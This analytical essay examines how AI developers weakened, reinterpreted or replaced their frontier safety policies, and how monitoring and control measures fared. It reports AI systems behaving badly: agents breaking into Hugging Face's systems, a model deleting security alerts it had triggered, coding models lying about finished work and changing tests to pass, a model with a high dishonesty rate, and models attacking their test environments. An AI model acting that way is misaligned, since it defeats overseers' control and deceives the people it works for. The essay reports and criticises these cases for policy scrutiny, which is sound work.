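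Greenblatt's more serious suspicion was that Anthropic had been breaking its own rule before changing it. The policy required ASL-3 security, or temporary restrictions if the company was not ready, as soon as it could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic could no longer rule this out for Opus 4 on 5 May. Until the rule changed on 14 May, it needed protection against employees with access to the weights, or temporary restrictions instead. If its protections met only the new standard, it would have been out of compliance for nine days.

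Greenblatt listed several innocent explanations. Anthropic may have had temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep. It may have deleted all copies of the weights outside secure storage until the new version took effect. Or it may have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after 14 May, at most eight days before the release. Greenblatt hoped that this last explanation was wrong, since delaying a decision until the standard has dropped would be especially bad. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because they know when the rule changed and when the model came out, but not when Anthropic made its decision about Opus 4.

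Greenblatt did not think that a temporary drop in security for Opus 4 mattered much in itself, and considered most other companies' policies worse. That seems right about the immediate danger. The timing is harder to excuse, because Anthropic wrote the old standard when it had no model that needed it, then relaxed it about a week before the first such model came out. Anthropic recorded the change and its reasons on its policy page. If it had also stated how many employees the exception covered and whether it had met the old standard up to 14 May, it would have answered most of the objections without helping anyone steal the model.

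### Whether Anthropic had defined ASL-4

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and so on for higher levels. It dropped this commitment in version 2.1, in March 2025, two months before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* appeared on the day of the release and argued that the company had broken one of its earliest promises. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, after which the ASL numbers referred to sets of safeguards instead of kinds of model. After the article was published, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

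The second reply is correct but incomplete. Anthropic's policy described models that would need more than ASL-3, such as those that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. The company had announced that Opus 4 was not one of them, which it could not have done without some description of them. But as Obsolete pointed out, Anthropic had originally promised to have both the thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching ASL-4, before it trained a model at ASL-3. Its policy in May 2025 had the thresholds but not the detailed tests.

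In May 2025, Anthropic had a general description of the next danger but no detailed tests for it, and its safeguards were incomplete. Greenblatt noted that the company expected to require stronger security once AI dramatically accelerated research but had not yet committed to doing so.

This matters because the timing affects what a company knows when it fills the gaps. A developer that defines the next level before reaching it doesn't know which of its models will be affected, how much money they will make or how far ahead its competitors will be. If it waits, it writes the rule when the model is already finished or nearly finished. Anthropic still had a good reason to drop the promise, since tests written in 2023 for the models of 2026 might well have been useless. It could have compromised by setting the consequences in advance and writing the tests later, since security standards become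 outdated more slowly than tests.

Obsolete and Anthropic also disagreed about how open the company had been. Obsolete originally complained that the public version history did not mention the change. It then added a correction, because a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page does discuss it. A reader commented that the change also appears at the very end of version 2.1. So Anthropic disclosed the change, but in a place where a journalist looking for it missed it at first.

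When Obsolete asked what a commitment was worth if Anthropic could withdraw it, the spokesperson replied that the company could not do so whenever it liked, because changes have to go through the board. That requirement prevents a hasty or careless change, but not one that everybody involved would find convenient.

### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

Both changes left Anthropic's central promise in place: if a model became too capable for the company's safeguards, Anthropic would stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards had caught up. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, withdrew that promise. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) mentioned the withdrawal in August, when OpenAI announced a slowdown of its own.

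Anthropic justified this with the collective action problem described in the policy's introduction. A careful developer that pauses alone lets careless developers set the pace. It also loses its influence on them and its access to the most capable models, which it needs for safety research. Anthropic concluded in the policy that such a pause "could result in a world that is less safe".

The conclusion follows only if a careful developer at the front reduces the danger from the others by more than it adds. Anthropic adds some danger because its models can be stolen, misused or misaligned like anyone else's, and its progress pushes competitors to move faster. It reduces danger through the safety methods it publishes and its influence on laws and other companies. Nobody has measured either effect well. Any developer can also make this argument. If five developers each consider themselves more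 careful than the other four, each can use the argument to justify carrying on, so all five continue.

The old policy contained an exit clause that let Anthropic go ahead despite risks above the level it considered acceptable, if it believed that was better than stopping. So even before February 2026, Anthropic was never bound to pause while a reckless competitor took the lead. But it would have had to invoke the clause and defend that decision for a particular model at a particular time. Much of the loosening comes from Anthropic now being able to continue by default, which leaves its critics to argue that it should stop.

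Greenblatt had answered a version of the collective-action argument nine months earlier. Some people dismissed Anthropic's security standards because less careful companies would soon build equally dangerous models, or release them for anyone to download. Greenblatt agreed this might happen, but said the policy was meant to describe what would keep the risks acceptable if every developer followed something similar. A standard can serve that purpose even while others ignore it, because governments and other companies can copy it, but not if the company that wrote it promises to follow it only when the others do.

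A commenter in the same discussion said a firm promise would also make it harder for investors to push Anthropic into spending less on safety. The collective-action argument doesn't address this. A company can cite a binding rule to refuse such pressure, but if the rule depends on what competitors do, shareholders can use the competitors' behavior to argue for cuts. The commenter also predicted that Anthropic would avoid outright violations of its policy by editing the text in ways it could defend, or by loosening it substantially and explaining that other companies took fewer precautions. Version 3.0 closely fits the second part of that prediction.

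The timing also raises a doubt about the argument. Anthropic already had competitors in September 2023, so it could have made the same case when it first promised to pause. Keeping the promise required no sacrifice then, because no model was near a threshold that would have triggered a pause. By February 2026, the company was finding it difficult to show that its newest model was below the threshold for entry-level research. Anthropic could reply that in 2023 it still had reason to hope its example would lead to similar promises elsewhere, or to laws that made them unnecessary. That reply is fair, and it would make the change an honest response to disappointment, but the promise would still have lasted only until keeping it was about to require a sacrifice.

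In June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic published a warning about models that improve themselves and called for a global pause. This is consistent with its reasoning in February, since a pause that everyone observes would not let careless developers get ahead. It is still unclear what the company would do if the danger arrived before developers agreed to pause.

### OpenAI stops rating persuasion

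OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, and one of the changes removed a threshold and the consequences of crossing it. Under the first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, autonomy and persuasion. It could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could continue developing one only if every rating was high or lower.

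Persuasion was one of the categories in which OpenAI's models scored highest. The system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, rated the model medium for persuasion and low for everything else. OpenAI had compared the model's political articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers. The AI was not more persuasive overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons, which put it just over the threshold for medium. Later system cards also rated o1, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 medium for persuasion. In a test based on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, o1's arguments ranked above roughly 80 to 90 percent of the human ones.

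Persuasion had not blocked the release of any of these models, because none was rated high, but medium was only one level below that. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced on 15 April that the company was focusing on the specific risks that matter most. The new version tracked biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the next day, and their system card had no persuasion rating.

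OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm, which requires harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also considered many of the risks a matter for society as a whole, and said it would deal with manipulation through its usage rules and misuse investigations. The argument has some merit, because an article that shifts a few opinions is a different kind of danger from a virus. Under the old scale, a model rated high for persuasion would have faced the same ban as one rated high for weapons.

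Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that persuasion partly needs a response from society but thought OpenAI was still responsible for its own part. Under the old definition, a model rated critical could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interests. Someone could use such a model to talk employees into handing over passwords or soldiers into disobeying orders, and it is hard to believe that this could never cause severe harm. Mowshowitz also put OpenAI's reasoning to o3, whose response called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject of research. A chatbot's assessment of its maker's policy is weak evidence. Mowshowitz's objection is still sound, because OpenAI's argument justifies dropping only the medium threshold and perhaps the high one, and OpenAI could have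 kept the critical one.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary policy but later had to address it again, because the European Union's Code of Practice lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks its signatories must assess. The company covers that risk in a separate document, published in May 2026, that explains how it complies with new laws.

### A clause about rivals

In the April 2025 announcement, OpenAI also explained when it might lower its requirements. If another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

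Anthropic acted on the same worry ten months later, but OpenAI's response was narrower. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until a competitor has released something dangerous, and it has to announce any change. Anthropic's version 3.0 gave up the promise without waiting for such a release. OpenAI's clause still loosens its policy, because before April 2025 a rival's behaviour was no reason to relax any requirement. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable and whether the added risk is meaningful.

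The third condition is difficult to apply consistently. Suppose a competitor has released a model that helps amateurs make weapons, and OpenAI has a similar one. OpenAI could argue that its own release adds almost nothing, since anyone who wants such help can already get it. A third company could then make the same argument by pointing to OpenAI's release. Each release looks harmless compared with the previous one, even if each makes such help a little cheaper or easier to find.

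Reactions to the rewrite as a whole were mixed. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman thought the new version connected tests and safeguards more sensibly than the old one. It also dealt prominently with the danger of misaligned models inside the company, which the old one covered in a single sentence. But Stein-Perlman did not consider the framework much of a commitment, because OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Stein-Perlman was also worried about the thresholds, especially the one for hacking.

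### Astra reaches the Critical level

A model first reached the framework's top level in the hacking category. The 2025 version has only two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at High, and must also have them during development for a model at Critical. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the Critical requirement as a commitment to pause development until the company has worked out further protections.

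OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for Astra. At the same time, it paused all internal work on the model that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the part of training in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Fortune reported that this was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety, and mentioned the framework's commitment in the same passage. A reader could easily infer that Astra's result had triggered the pause.

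The dates don't fit that conclusion. On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause as already over, but it had announced the news about Astra only eleven days before, so the pause must have begun before that announcement. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the pause had followed the Hugging Face incident, in which the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved. The best-known pause of the summer was therefore caused by an accident. Crossing the threshold led to a less visible pause, which affected only the work on Astra that was not yet secure enough. A significant amount of that work was still on hold on 18 August.

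The evidence that Astra was at Critical became much stronger over the following weeks. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Working with experts, it took over a well-protected browser completely and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. The threshold requires a model to find and use unknown flaws in many such systems without human help. One browser and one operating system don't amount to many systems, but the determination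 seems reasonable and, if anything, cautious.

OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September and announced in the same post that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The framework's pause was written for a model rated Critical without adequate safeguards, and OpenAI never officially had a model in that position. The timing may simply reflect how long the tests took. It also means that the pause, the framework's strictest consequence, has never applied on its own terms, even though a model has reached the level that triggers it.

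The safeguards had improved a great deal. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has filters in addition to the model's own refusals. It recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident by giving the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol took the opportunity in 56 percent of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI reported only percentages, not the number of tests, and a clean record is weak evidence about rare behaviour unless that number is large.

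The framework leaves OpenAI to judge whether all this was sufficient, and the company's leadership can reject the advice of the internal group that reviews the safeguards. Stein-Perlman's complaint about the missing level of assurance applies here, because there was no published threshold that 91.5 percent would meet and 85 percent would not. OpenAI argued that it had met its requirements, rather than relying on the clause about rivals. That is a stronger claim, and outsiders can try to refute it.

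### The rewrite OpenAI announced

While the work on Astra was still under way, OpenAI decided that its Preparedness Framework was inadequate. It wrote on 18 August that it would "evolve" the document and needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dates from 2023 and no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building.

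OpenAI's monitoring did not cover the model that broke out in the Hugging Face incident. It had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses that the company considered most dangerous. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what that model could do. A threshold is little help in such a case, because the safeguards depend on the same mistaken estimate of the model's abilities.

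OpenAI therefore extended several protections to models below Critical. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated only High. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

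OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it set stricter requirements for safety and security, and restarted it on 28 August. These changes tightened the rules after the results were in, so they are as much a post-hoc revision as Anthropic's exception for insiders. Nobody has complained that OpenAI changed its rules after the fact, and people rarely object when a company makes its own work harder. But the new requirements for training were not in the framework, so OpenAI could relax them without editing it.

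A new version of the framework would make that harder. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines and reported that the company was still working on a framework "to codify these practices". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. Safety cases are used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI wants similar documentation before it continues any leading reinforcement learning run, but calls full safety cases an aspiration for now. The publications listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November included no new Preparedness Framework. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

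These steps all suggest that the rules will become tighter, especially for training and internal use. OpenAI wants its thresholds to "better reflect the capabilities of future models", but it is unclear how they will change. It is also unclear who will apply the new rules and thresholds. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

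The most urgent gap is that the current framework has no level above Critical, which Astra has already reached for hacking. A successor ten times as good at breaking into computers would get the same rating, and OpenAI would have no further threshold to show when the safeguards it built for Astra are no longer enough. OpenAI now needs a higher level, whereas Anthropic once promised to define its next level before needing it.

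## Deciding that a rule does not apply to a result

A developer can avoid a consequence without changing the text of its policy by deciding that the policy doesn't cover the result. Some interpretation is unavoidable, because nobody can write a rule that foresees every model. But the developer has in effect revised the rule if it announces an exempting interpretation only after a result appears to trigger the rule as written. For example, Alder might exempt its June model on the grounds that updates aren't "new models". That would be applying the rule if Alder had written in March that updates don't count, but changing it if Alder first said so on 11 June, the day after the result.

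Three developers have announced that they interpret a rule as not applying to a result. xAI and OpenAI did so in documents about a particular model, and Google did so in reply to questions from a watchdog group.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025. In its section on loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, xAI (2025) set a condition for releasing a model: "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

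MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is a benchmark that separates lying from being wrong. Testers ask the model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, and ask again in a situation that pushes it to lie. For example, a model lies if it confirms in a neutral conversation that a company recalled a toaster, then denies the recall when told to write as the company's press officer. The denial would not count as a lie if the model had never known about the recall or had given inconsistent answers to the neutral question. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

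Six days after the framework appeared, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for a new coding model, almost 22 points over the limit. xAI released the model anyway, reasoning that it was intended for coding and that few people would use it as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". xAI did not mention the limit. Its launch announcement said that it had quietly released the model the week before under the codename "sonic", so people were already using a version of it around the time the framework came out.

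Stein-Perlman objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the limit applied "full stop", whatever a model's abilities or use. That is plainly how the sentence reads. xAI also undercut its own argument by explaining in the card that it ran its general safety tests because customers can use the model as an ordinary chatbot.

The exemption is hard to justify even for a model that only writes code. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports the view of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such policies, that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with coding agents because they act as well as talk. Dishonesty is also a practical problem in coding. One developer quoted in Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* complained that OpenAI's coding model, like all the others, "will still lie about finishing work"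 and change tests to make them pass.

xAI had two better arguments available. It suggested in the card that the high rate came partly from training the model to answer every request without clear harmful intent. A model trained that way will write the press officer's denial because someone asked for it, so MASK may partly measure obedience. Stein-Perlman, no friend of the framework, thought the benchmark had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If so, dropping the limit might have been a sound correction. But the same flaw would affect the results of chatbots, and xAI gave no reason to keep the limit for them.

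xAI had also written in its framework that for some types of release, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identified. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that goes only to trusted defenders. xAI could have made this argument for Grok Code Fast 1, but it would have had to explain what benefit outweighed the risk. Instead it argued that the risk was small, which this clause doesn't cover.

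Later Grok models came in close to the limit. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists a dishonesty rate of 47 percent when the model reasons before answering and 63 percent when it doesn't. The August framework didn't specify which mode counts, so the same model was either just under the limit or well over it. Gallagher reports an "honesty rate" of 49 percent for Grok 4.1 Thinking, "just below the threshold", which only makes sense if the figure is a dishonesty rate. An honesty rate of 49 percent wouldn't show whether the model had passed, because some answers are neither honest nor lies. A one-point margin is also small, since chance alone can shift a score near 50 percent by about three points either way on a test of 1,000 questions.

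xAI reissued its framework under a new name in December 2025 and again in June 2026, and both versions still include the tendency to deceive users among the behaviours it evaluates. The test, however, has changed. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, the company now uses a modified version of MASK. Fifty percent on the modified questions may be easier or harder to stay under than 50 percent on the originals, and readers can't tell which unless xAI reports one model's score on both.

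### The condition OpenAI read into its framework

OpenAI's rule was less clear than xAI's, and OpenAI's reading of its rule had more support in the text. On 5 February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. A table in its Preparedness Framework lists the requirements for this level, which are security controls, safeguards against misuse and, for "large-scale internal deployment", safeguards against misalignment. The misalignment safeguards protect against a model that pursues harmful aims of its own, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems.

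OpenAI did not apply the misalignment safeguards. In a note near the end of the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. The wording could suggest that every model rated High for hacking needed these safeguards. OpenAI had meant to require them only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction.

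This condition appears in the framework, but in a different column of the table. There OpenAI explains that the safeguards address the danger of a model getting around the company's isolated test environments and monitoring, which could undermine its control of every other risk. OpenAI qualifies that danger with the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". If the safeguards exist to prevent something that only an autonomous model can do, requiring them for other models seems pointless. It is reasonable to read a rule in light of its purpose, and this purpose was already in the framework before February.

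OpenAI's later reading, that the requirement for misalignment safeguards never arises for a model that lacks autonomy, conflicts with the framework's text. An appendix lists the claims by which the company can show that its safeguards are good enough. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", and the evidence OpenAI suggests for it is that the model fails a set of long-range autonomy tests. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI has to show it with evidence.

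The difference mattered because OpenAI could not have provided that evidence. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact, and conceded that this would be inadequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. Without the new reading, OpenAI would have had to build stronger safeguards or restrict how its own staff used the model.

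In April 2025, before any result depended on the rule, Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarised the High level for hacking as triggering misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, with no condition about autonomy. The summary included the word "probably", so the text was not perfectly clear even to a careful reader. Still, OpenAI did not publish its narrower reading until ten months later, in the same document as the result.

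Mowshowitz thought the original passage was unambiguous and the broader requirement was the better policy. He reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, looked into the matter separately and found the company's explanations unconvincing. The wording about the danger makes the passage slightly ambiguous, but the appendix makes the critics' reading the better one.

Mowshowitz's second objection holds even if OpenAI was right about the wording. If safeguards depend on autonomy and OpenAI can't rule autonomy out, it should assume that the model has it. OpenAI did this for hacking. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level, but it applied that level because it couldn't rule it out. For autonomy, however, OpenAI avoided one of the consequences of the High rating on the grounds that it did "not yet have evidence" of the ability.

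The available evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested the model before release, reported in *Model Evaluation* that the model completed none of the scenarios in a test of long, multi-stage attacks and consistently failed to adapt when its early assumptions proved wrong. That supports OpenAI's position. But in OpenAI's own simulated networks, the model succeeded in 80 percent of scenarios, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor, and OpenAI took this to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model found a key in a log file, used it to get into the security monitoring system and deleted the alerts it had set off. A US government testing centre saw it make progress on hard hacking tasks over tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert misbehaviour but stronger sabotage skills than in any model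 it had tested before. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do, which is the kind of argument OpenAI used for its exemption.

OpenAI stood by its position in a statement reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). A spokesperson said that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in the substitute tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, replied that OpenAI should have either followed its plan or updated it before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, similarly said that California's law allows companies to change their policies, but not to violate them or lie about them.

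OpenAI deserves some credit for drawing attention to the problem. Fewer people would have noticed the missing safeguards if it had kept quiet about the note. Mowshowitz also recognized the awkward fact that a company with a vaguer policy and a less candid report would have attracted less criticism.

The condition that OpenAI had read into its rule became a problem for the company in July, when two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, broke into Hugging Face's systems, reportedly working without human direction for days. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...* (2026), Johnston argued that the model behind the attack "clearly" had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. The question is fair, since OpenAI's monitoring hadn't covered the model that broke out. OpenAI had promised in February to make its meaning more explicit in a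 future version of the framework, which it was still working on in late September.

### An update that Google treated as the same model

Google's case depended on what counts as the same model. On 12 February 2026 the company released an update of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer reasoning about hard problems. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reported a score of 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent.

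Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any for the new Deep Think. By Gallagher's account, a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, the company said that it had also carried out additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

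The quoted sentence concerns what an update can do, not whether the underlying model is new, so the first answer doesn't address the rule. A developer can make the same model far more capable by letting it reason for longer, try many solutions or use better tools. Deep Think exists to make a model more capable in this way. If using the same model were enough to exempt an update, the rule's words about performance would have almost no effect.

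Google can't easily deny that the February update to Deep Think materially increased performance, given how it advertised the update. It announced a gold-medal standard on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and called the ARC-AGI-2 score "unprecedented". The jump from 31.1 to 84.6 percent is larger than the update's own effect, because it compares Deep Think with the ordinary model rather than with the previous version of Deep Think. Solving abstract puzzles also isn't dangerous in itself.

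Google's second answer is stronger. The quoted sentence requires Google to evaluate, not necessarily to publish, so Google may have fully complied if the additional evaluations covered the dangers in its framework. Outsiders would have no way to check. Mowshowitz complained that the release came with "zero safety discussions whatsoever", although Google did publish a separate document, *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026). It explained how Google had run the capability benchmarks, including which version of each test it used, but not how Google had tested for danger.

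The Midas Project makes a more serious accusation. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the group infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this model. If so, Google had spent that week citing evaluations of the wrong model. The timing makes the inference plausible but doesn't prove it. Google could have improved the old model's reasoning mode while finishing the new model, and the spokesperson had said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Google could settle the question by naming the model behind the update and dating the additional evaluations.

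### What a clear clause would say

Vague wording makes such readings possible because it leaves the decision until the result is in, when a strict reading can delay a product. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But it can matter even when everyone acts in good faith, because people choosing between two defensible readings will tend to find the one that avoids a delay more convincing.

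The developer also usually decides which reading is right. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group settles any doubt about whether a model is covered, and the company's leadership appoints the group's members. Outsiders can object, but only the company can define the words in dispute. After the Hugging Face incident, Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models had reached the Critical level, and the company didn't answer. Johnston thought they had, on a plain reading, but conceded that the definition left room for dispute. One route to Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that those in the attack were severe enough.

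xAI's limit had none of these problems. It had a number, a named test and no exception for coding models, and xAI still released a model that was far over it. So clear wording doesn't force a company to comply. It does make the breach easy to see: anyone who compares 71.9 with 50 can tell that the model failed, whereas the dispute over OpenAI's safeguards takes several pages of textual argument.

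Some vagueness is also useful, because a rule that tries to list every future kind of update will have gaps. OpenAI's framework handles this fairly well in its section on scope, which covers new models, significant changes to how people can use an existing model, and small updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The word "unexpectedly" is a mistake, because a developer could argue that it had expected the increase. Without that word, the clause would cover an update like Deep Think whatever the company called it.

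Alder could rewrite its March rule on the same principle:

- The rule covers every model, update and mode that customers or staff can use, whatever its name or purpose.
- Alder tests each of them on the original 50 programs, in the setting that gives the highest score.
- If the score reaches 25 tasks, or if Alder can't complete the test, the release waits.
- The only exceptions are those listed in the rule, and Alder publishes its reasons before it uses one.
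- If the wording proves unclear, the stricter reading applies to every model already tested, and a clarification applies only to later ones.

The third and fifth points are the most important. The third requires a company to assume the worse answer when nobody can measure a condition, such as long-range autonomy in February 2026. The fifth lets a company fix a badly drafted sentence without exempting the model whose result exposed the problem.

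Under such a rule, a drafting mistake can hold up a harmless model. If OpenAI had followed one, it would have had to strengthen its internal safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex or limit its own staff's use of the model. Irregular had found the model poor at long-range planning, so this might have been unnecessary. But OpenAI would have started building the stronger monitoring five months before the Hugging Face incident, instead of after it.

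## Replacing the tests once models pass them

A clearly worded rule can still stop working if models become too capable for the test behind it. Suppose Alder keeps its March rule word for word, and a year later a new model solves 48 of the 50 programs. Alder's staff don't think the model is dangerous, because the programs are short and have one flaw each, unlike the software that runs a bank. So the company retires the programs and orders harder ones. Before those are ready, it releases the model based on the opinion of its own security team.

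Alder deliberately set the line of 25 tasks low so that it could rule out danger in models that fell below it. When a model passes, Alder loses its easy proof of safety, but the result doesn't show that the model is dangerous. It is reasonable for Alder to look for better evidence, as long as that evidence could also count against the model. If Alder responds to every passed test with a harder test and never with safeguards, no result can trigger the threshold, however alarming its definition sounds.

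Alder can guard against this by writing down beforehand which score on the new test, or which answers from the security team, would trigger the safeguards. It should also apply the safeguards until the new test is ready, as a rule-out standard requires.

### Anthropic's testing rules in 2024

Anthropic loosened its testing rules in October 2024, when its models were still well below every threshold. The first version of its policy had required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. After finishing a round three days late, the company doubled the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had made its teams test often when they should have been improving the tests.

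That was a fair trade at the time, because a careless test can miss an ability. Stein-Perlman, in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, accepted a six-month interval for the moment but worried about later models, which might be close to a threshold and improving fast. The wording was also loose, because Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed. If it checked after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, the full tests would start late without breaking the rule. A member of Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, which reviews the company's own assessments, replied that the policy did promise full tests at least every six months.

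Anthropic also disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. This matters for a rule-out test because a low score may reflect the testers' effort rather than the model's ability. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. Stein-Perlman didn't believe this, since the company had earlier written that it had probably underestimated Claude 3 substantially. The employee clarified that the underestimate was significant but that the models were too far from the thresholds for it to matter. That was a good answer in 2024, but it becomes weaker as models approach the thresholds.

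The longest argument was about the placeholder tasks for autonomy. Under the first policy, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could do more than half of the tasks of a certain kind, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic picked five such tasks, and in its report on Claude 3 Opus it treated them as a "yellow line", its term for a score above which it can no longer rule the danger out. Stein-Perlman at first wrongly accused the company of passing off its real threshold as an early warning, but withdrew the accusation after another commenter found from the text that the threshold applied to all tasks of that kind, not just those five.

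The commenter still thought the five tasks made a poor warning, and the arithmetic supports this. A model that can do exactly half of all such tasks has an even chance of solving at most two of five picked at random. Anthropic counted a task as solved if the model managed it once in ten tries, which may have partly offset this.

Version 2.0 required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold, and let Anthropic choose the evidence. At first the company mostly kept using automated tests with cutoffs set in advance. Once its models passed those tests, it could no longer rely on them.

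### Past the line by four thousandths

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was the first model for which Anthropic could not rule out the entry-level research threshold with automated tests alone. Some tests were engineering problems, such as making low-level code run faster. Others were small research exercises based on projects and training materials from the company's own researchers. The table gives some results for Opus 4.5 and two later models, Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Mythos Preview (April 2026).

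| Test | Rule-out line | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research exercises, weighted score | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times | 252 times | 190 times | 399 times |
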